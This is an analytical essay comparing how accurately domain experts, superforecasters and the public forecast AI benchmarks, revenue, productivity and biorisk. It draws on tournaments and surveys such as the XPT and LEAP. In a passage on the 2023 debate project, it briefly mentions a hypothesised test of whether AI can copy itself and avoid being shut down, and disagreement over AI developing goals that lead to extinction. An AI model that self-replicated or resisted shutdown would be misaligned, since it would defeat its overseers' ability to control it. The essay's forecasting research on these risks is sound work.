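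The AI specialists were also not typical of AI researchers. The organizers approached academic departments, company laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the most qualified applicants. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about advanced AI. Selecting experts this way could have raised their forecasts of benchmark scores, regardless of their knowledge. The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject.

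### The four AI outcomes

Three of the AI questions were about benchmark scores. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth AI question was the Mathematical Olympiad question. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

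| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the experts were closer every time. To see how strongly this favors the experts, one can multiply the four ratios:

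2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. (65 is the product of the unrounded ratios.) The log scores show the same result, totaling 10.4 for the superforecasters and 6.2 for the experts. The difference of 4.2 is the natural logarithm of 65.

But the outcomes were not independent. All of them depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would miss all four at once. Suppose AI progress could be either fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the four outcomes has an 80% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 2% chance. A group that gives fast progress a 29% chance will put each outcome at

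0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.02 ≈ 25%

which is the experts' average. A group that gives fast progress a 10% chance will put each outcome at about 10%, the superforecasters' average. The chance that all four happen is then

- first group: 0.29 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 11.9%
- second group: 0.10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1%

with a negligible addition from the slow scenario. The ratio is 2.9, because the groups disagreed about one thing, the chance of fast progress. Someone who ignored the connection would raise the ratio for a single question, 2.5, to the fourth power and get about 40.

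A policymaker who starts out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should be 98% confident in the experts' view if the evidence favors it 65 to 1, but only 74% confident if the evidence favors it 2.9 to 1. The real outcomes were probably less closely connected than in this example. AI could have become good at reading comprehension without learning to write proofs, and the Olympiad result came almost three years after the forecasts. So the evidence is somewhat stronger than 2.9 to 1, but much closer to that than to 65 to 1.

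### All subjects together

The experts' advantage on these four questions disappears in the tournament as a whole. Over the 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a normal distribution, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

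A large lead on four questions can easily disappear in an average of 38. When the four AI answers are treated as yes/no forecasts, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters have 0.82. If superforecasters did better by an average of 0.03 on the other 34 questions, the two groups would tie overall. The 38 questions also include other indicators of AI progress, so the four may make the experts' advantage on AI look larger than it was.

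In climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters came closer than specialists to the cost of green hydrogen, as mentioned earlier, and to the amount of carbon dioxide that machines captured from the air in 2024. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists were more optimistic about the technology in both cases.

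This makes it less clear that the AI experts were more accurate because they knew more. Specialists who were just more optimistic about their own technology would also have been more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The climate evidence is weak because it comes from two outcomes and at most nine climate specialists, who were different people from the AI specialists. But the AI results alone can't distinguish knowledge from optimism, for the same reason that the wind forecasts couldn't.

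Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference in accuracy between the groups. But the medians did not outperform a rule that continued the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they outperformed one that assumed no change.

Those results cover all subjects, and the no-change rule must have done much worse on the AI benchmarks. Predicting that scores would stay at their 2022 levels would have been further off than either group's forecast, because both groups expected some improvement and the actual improvement was larger than either expected. It is less clear how well trend extrapolation would have done. As the FrontierMath example showed, the result for a young benchmark depends heavily on the starting date, and a forecaster in 2022 had only a short history.

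More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

### Earlier contests

Forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH before the XPT. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and that the actual results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still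 too low.

Steinhardt, one of the researchers who improved, registered forecasts in mid-2022 for the following summer. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast range and the MMLU score at the 66th. Outcomes near the middle are a good sign, but two are too few to establish calibration. Specialists may have learned faster from the first year's failure because they understood which methods had caused the jump in scores. However, Steinhardt's evidence about other researchers includes the XPT's forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so the second-year result partly repeats the XPT's finding.

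A larger set of questions shows that forecasters do not underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the site's combined forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The questions fell into four categories:

| Category | Example | Direction of the error |
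|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on an image test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Speed of the top supercomputers | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | New papers in a subfield | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, perhaps by chance |

The forecasts showed no bias overall because the errors in different categories cancelled out. A group that expects rapid change on every measure would therefore have beaten a more cautious group on the benchmarks and lost to it on computing power and publications, even if neither group knew more. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI. For example, supercomputers in the rankings mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

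The Metaculus forecasts were also not very accurate. On the scale that Prieto uses, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over all possible values scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, even though the tournament offered prizes. Questions that ran for two years scored no worse than those that ran for less than one. Questions with more forecasters didn't score better, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

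An earlier Metaculus series on AI had invited a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts, who averaged 1.77 on the same scale. The two series asked different questions, and only 11 of the resolved questions in the earlier one were about quantities, so the invited forecasters may just have had easier ones. Their score therefore doesn't show that combining the two kinds of forecaster works best.

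### How LEAP works

The XPT collected its forecasts before ChatGPT was released, whereas LEAP has surveyed the same panel every month since 2025. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. On a question about benchmark scores, fewer than half of them are therefore domain experts in the sense used here, although Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

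For most quantities, panelists give a median forecast and 25th and 75th percentiles, and explain their reasoning. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as the survey of conference authors took. Superforecasters seem to have put in even more effort, since 47% of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. So if specialists forecast more accurately in LEAP, greater effort is unlikely to be the reason.

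One of LEAP's best-known results was misreported at first. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The first version of the paper said that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

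The experts' 23% is the share of the panel they expected to call progress rapid, not the probability they gave to rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel agrees might give the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out, and it now describes 23% as the expected share of panelists. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from these answers, so the figure should not be scored as a forecast that rapid progress was unlikely.

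### Scoring the 2025 forecasts

LEAP's benchmark questions are easier to score. In the first waves, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. Unless the benchmark changes again, the experts' forecast will be at least 19 percentage points too low and the public's at least 44. About 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, so AI passed the central estimates of the other 77% four years early.

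In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected mistakes in the benchmark. These forecasting errors are harder to interpret because panelists were forecasting scores on the uncorrected version. The correction doesn't affect the ranking of the groups, since they were all forecasting the same test.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, were overtaken sooner. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

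These percentages are imprecise because the set GPT-5.2 attempted had only 15 hard problems. A score of 33% means five solved, 53% would mean eight, and the median expert's 14% is about two. By comparison, FrontierMath's main tiers contain 295 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On a 15-problem test, a model that solves a third of such problems on average will often score 12 percentage points higher or lower by luck, and the "best score" belongs to whichever of many models was luckiest. Forecasters who accounted for this would have expected a somewhat higher record than the leading models' typical ability suggested. Luck probably could not account for a score of 53%.

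The groups differed little in accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average among experts, superforecasters and the public, but still much too low. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, almost twice the median expert's forecast. Forecasts within each group varied so much that many superforecasters were more accurate than the typical expert.

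Experts also disagree widely with one another. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. On whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. Given OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the first quarter earned Brier scores better than 0.04 and the second quarter earned scores worse than 0.49. The gap between the median expert and the median superforecaster is unlikely to be that large on any LEAP question, so knowing which experts to ask would have helped much more than knowing whether to ask experts or superforecasters.

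That is hard to know in advance. The question can't resolve "no" until after 2040, so it favors the optimists for now. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like the programming benchmark and see what they believe about other topics.

Not everyone with AI experience was too cautious in 2025. The AI Digest survey, where most forecasters claimed such experience, asked for scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

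| Benchmark | Tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Of these four forecasts, two were almost exact and one was too high. The AI Digest and LEAP forecasts differed most on FrontierMath. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, but the typical AI Digest respondent had expected 40% by the end of 2025. The AI Digest survey was open to anyone interested, while LEAP recruited prominent people whom policymakers might consult. The less eminent AI Digest sample was right, and these two groups of people who know about AI differed by at least as much as experts and superforecasters usually do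 within LEAP.

Todd's review of October 2026, the most recent attempt to rank the groups, puts AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public. This agrees with the XPT and with LEAP's early waves, in which superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts where the two disagreed. But Todd is a member of the panel commenting on a handful of questions, some of them about revenue and adoption, and did not calculate a proper score for each group.

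### The order reverses in 2026

Todd's ranking mostly reflects forecasts from 2025. By early 2026, superforecasters had begun to expect faster progress than experts on some important measures of capability.

One of these is the time horizon calculated by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. At the time of a LEAP survey that began on April 20, 2026, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The table gives the median forecasts from that survey, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and from an earlier survey about AI's own skill at forecasting.

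| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First 80% horizon of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters' results on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 are almost the same, and AI caught up with them quickly. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that forecast was on track. If he was right, all three groups' forecasts were far too low.

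The medians for eight-hour tasks are further apart, and they fit poorly with the short-range ones. The number of times a horizon must double to get from one length to another is

Doublings = log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

Going from 1.5 hours in April to the experts' 3.4 hours in December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings. At the same pace, that would happen around September 2027, but the experts' date of 2030 allows four years for it, or one doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' dates also imply a sharp slowdown, but a smaller one, to one doubling every 20 months.

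Some panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or of longer tasks to train on. Or they may have extrapolated the recent trend to forecast December and then chosen a year that sounded reasonable for a harder goal, as Alexander suspected the conference authors did. If so, the superforecasters were only slightly more consistent. Some of the two-year gap between the medians could be chance, because the panel had only about 60 superforecasters.

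If AI reaches six hours by the end of 2026, eight hours would be less than half a doubling away. At one doubling every seven months, that would take about three more months. Both groups' forecast dates would then be too late, the superforecasters' by less.

The two groups also forecast when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. This three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance to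 after 2065.

Superforecasters may have moved further because their forecasts in 2022 and 2025 had been more cautious, which left them more to correct than specialists who had expected fast progress all along. Frequent revision is also one of the habits that distinguished accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. In the nine months before the spring survey, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's overall importance more than the experts did. If this explanation is right, experts' knowledge of AI gave them an early lead that generalists could later make up by watching the results.

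The question about ForecastBench is unusual because superforecasters are the domain experts on it and the computer scientists are closer to outsiders. The benchmark compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with a set of superforecasters' results from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the Forecasting Research Institute as calling superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress", so the people nearest to the work again expected the fastest progress.

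They also seem to have been closer to the truth. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported results consistent with the best AI systems matching the superforecasters, but not clearly beating them. *The copier line* questions how much skill this demonstrates. On some questions, both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see a prediction market's price, and a system could score well by copying it. Of the 527 entries that the post tested, 437 did significantly worse than the market price. An AI system can match superforecasters on such questions without adding any information beyond the market price, so even matching them on the benchmark would leave open how well AI can forecast when there is no price to copy.

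## Forecasting what AI can do and forecasting what follows from it

Someone could forecast an AI system's benchmark score exactly and still know little about how useful the system will be. Forecasts about AI are of at least four kinds, and the technology itself decides less of the outcome with each row of this table:

| Kind of forecast | Example | What else decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best score on a programming benchmark | How developers run the test |
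| Use | AI companies' revenue, or the share of work hours that AI assists | Prices, habits, workplace rules |
| Effect | How much time AI saves programmers, or how much harm it does | Which tasks people give it, and how much checking the results need |
| Long-run outcome | A catastrophe by 2100 | All of the above, plus decades of responses by governments and companies |

### How far technical training reaches

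To forecast an effect of AI, a person needs at least three estimates: what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, and what will change when they do. Training in machine learning bears directly on only the first. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and multiply together, then on a logarithmic scale

(total error)² = (capability error)² + (use error)² + (effect error)²

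Suppose an outsider's typical error is 1 on each of the three estimates, and a researcher halves the first error but does no better on the other two. The researcher's error is then 50% smaller when forecasting capability. It is 21% smaller when forecasting use, which combines the first two errors (√1.25 against √2), and 13% smaller when forecasting effects, which combines all three (√2.25 against √3).

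By this reasoning, specialists' advantage should shrink as the question moves away from the technology, but not become a disadvantage. Outsiders would forecast effects better only if specialists were worse at the later estimates, perhaps because specialists expect people to adopt anything that works. Some specialists may be better at those estimates. For example, staff at an AI company, unlike academic researchers, can see how fast its sales are growing.

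### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The AI Digest survey put several kinds of question to the same 421 people. They came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and their views were unusual. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Epoch AI counted how often it did:

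| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
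| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what the forecasters intended. On the other two questions the average was 65%. (The OSWorld figure may be slightly off, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3%.)

These forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so they were not simply too excited about AI or too cautious. When the survey began, about 0.4% of Americans named technology as the top problem. A forecast of no change in that share would have missed by 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1.4. For revenue, a forecast of no change would have been much less accurate than the forecasters' predictions.

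Two questions are too few to show that people with AI experience are generally worse at forecasting consequences. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters simply had worse data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. Every new model gets a public score on several benchmarks, but AI companies' revenue figures often reach the public late and through leaks.

The survey also included questions that depended partly on a company's decisions. OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were in several areas, and forecasters gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no result because OpenAI dropped the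 category, which even a forecaster who understood the models perfectly might not have foreseen.

### Revenue and working hours in LEAP

LEAP's forecasters underestimated use too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

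Another LEAP question is about the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, as estimated by the St. Louis Fed or a similar study. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so the 2025 forecast implied no growth for a year. The actual share at the end of 2025 was 5.7%, according to Todd. If it keeps growing at that pace, it will pass the experts' 2027 forecast around the end of 2026.

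Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there have been none. But assuming no change would have led to the same forecast.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Economists and machine-learning specialists forecast the result of a randomized trial of AI's usefulness to programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The forecasters read a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the programmers' experience with AI tools.

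| Source | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning specialists, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, forecast | −24% |
| The programmers, looking back afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The machine-learning specialists, who came from leading AI companies and universities, did no better than the economists. Both groups did worse than a forecast of no effect would have. Becker and colleagues paid most forecasters up to $50, minus an amount that grew with the square of the error. Under that formula, a forecast matching the economists' average would have earned about $18, and a forecast of no effect about $49.

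The programmers knew their work well enough that their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, even after weeks of using it. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI slowed them down because the projects were large and the programmers already knew them thoroughly. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the code they did accept. A researcher who knows how a model scores on benchmarks won't necessarily know how much time people spend checking its work.

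The trial covered one kind of programming, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. It also included only 16 programmers, so the estimate was imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39% more time. Even that range is far from what the specialists predicted.

The forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first trial and 4% for the newcomers, though neither estimate ruled out zero effect. METR (2026) considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks rather than risk having to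 do them without AI, and others declined to take part.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them, which saves 25% overall. If the programmer keeps four of those five out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 8%.

METR has since run a pilot in which everyone was given the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. Using the same task for everyone avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

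Time saved is also only one measure of AI's effect. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, because AI can change which tasks people choose to do. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict how much faster people work with AI and still misjudge how much more value they create.

### Test scores and practical help in biology

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts about AI and biological risk from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of virology problems. Most people in both groups said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from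 large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The biologists understood what the test measured, but most were not experts in how fast AI was improving. Their forecasts were wrong about a capability, and Williams and colleagues had asked about its consequences separately. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, but at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A policymaker who learns that the capability came early can therefore switch to the second figure without surveying the specialists again. Nobody can check the accuracy of the 1.5% yet. Even in 2029, a year without an epidemic will be weak evidence because it is almost equally likely under both figures.

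Forecasters made the opposite error about practical help. In a later trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with access to AI and the internet and the rest with the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts of how many would complete all three main tasks with the results:

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI |
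|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 20 people would have succeeded with AI.

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Most of the virologists' error was unrelated to AI. They overestimated how well novices would do without it by 23 percentage points, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 points and the superforecasters' by eight, so the two groups were about equally wrong about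 what AI would add.

These forecasts were mostly too low on AI's capabilities and use, and too high on how much it would help people in practice. The finding about practical help rests on two trials of AI from 2025, and newer models may help people more. Machine-learning specialists forecast the XPT's benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did, but neither trial showed a similar lead for specialists.

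Experts' disagreements about the economy also come mostly from the later steps. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case. They could then split the disagreement into two parts:

Total variance = variance from different views of AI progress + variance from different views of its effects

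Experts' long-run economic forecasts differed more because they disagreed about the effects of AI at a given level of capability than because they disagreed about how capable AI will be.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

A track record would be most useful for the most distant forecasts. In the XPT, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If the forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions had favored either the higher or the lower estimates, a policymaker would have had some reason to favor them too.

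The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of several long-run risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

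A weak relationship could still exist. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk were 0.2, the observed correlation could shrink to 0.1 because scores on 38 questions measure skill only roughly. With 169 participants, chance alone typically produces correlations of about ±0.08 (1/√169), so 0.1 would be indistinguishable from zero. Most of the questions were also not about AI.

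Another difficulty is that people who disagree about 2100 may expect the same things in the meantime. Morris points out in a post on plans for later tournaments that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the XPT's short-run questions. If one person thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe and another thinks it almost certainly won't, but both gave a 70% chance to some result in 2024, that result supports both views equally.

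A reader commenting on the XPT announcement questioned the long-run estimates. In the tournament's survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less sensitive to wording than the public, but no one had tested by how much.

### Why debate did not bring the two sides together

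Months of argument in the XPT changed few minds. Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

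But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Participants who discussed the tournament afterward gave more practical reasons for the lack of agreement. They said replies could take over a week and many notes looked hastily written, and one thought identifying with a team had made people stubborn.

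*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an attempt to remove some of these obstacles. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. All of the worried group were domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the debate was not what had changed their minds.

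The institute considered four explanations:

- **Poor engagement or misunderstanding.** This looked unlikely, since everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.
- **Different expectations for the years to 2030.** These accounted for little of the gap.
- **Different expectations for the long run.** Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the others). But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics.
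- **Different views of the world in general.** Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. But the organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the project provides little evidence of how often ordinary experts and forecasters would fail to converge.

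Participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Another question that mattered a lot to both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

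### Using a track record for distant questions

A policymaker who weighted the two groups in the 2023 project equally would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 10%. Counting the XPT's AI results as 2.9-to-1 evidence for the worried group would raise that group's weight to 74% and the estimate to about 15%.

That step assumes that people who forecast test scores better also know more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The XPT's near-zero correlations don't support this. A good record on benchmarks is better evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive than about whether it will cause a catastrophe, but both groups in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Benchmark scores don't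 test forecasts about any of these questions.

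## Cognitive scientists, philosophers and economists on AI

How AI systems will behave, and how people will respond to them, are not purely questions for computer scientists. Cognitive scientists, who study how minds work, have forecast AI's progress since the field began, and so have some philosophers. The argument that studying the mind should help has four steps:

1. AI developers are trying to reproduce human abilities.
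2. People who study the mind know what those abilities consist of.
3. They can therefore see which parts an AI system lacks.
4. Knowing what is missing helps them predict how long the work will take.

Economists have a separate argument, which is more about how AI will be used than about what it will be able to do. They have studied how slowly earlier inventions such as the electric motor spread and what held them back, so they should be better than engineers at forecasting how quickly people will adopt AI.

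Step 3 is doubtful because AI may gain an ability in a different way from people. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess-only program would ever beat every human player, because that would take general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do.

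The online essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that the best way to do one simple task may be quite different from the best way to do many tasks at once. A psychologist who knows how people solve a laboratory puzzle may therefore look for a component that a system trained on a vast range of text does not need.

Step 4 also has a gap, because someone can recognize what AI lacks without knowing how soon it will be developed.

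### Simon, Newell and Dreyfus

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. A reasonable candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. Both took about four times as long as predicted. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that, by the time of these predictions, people were already widely discussing whether computers could discover proofs.

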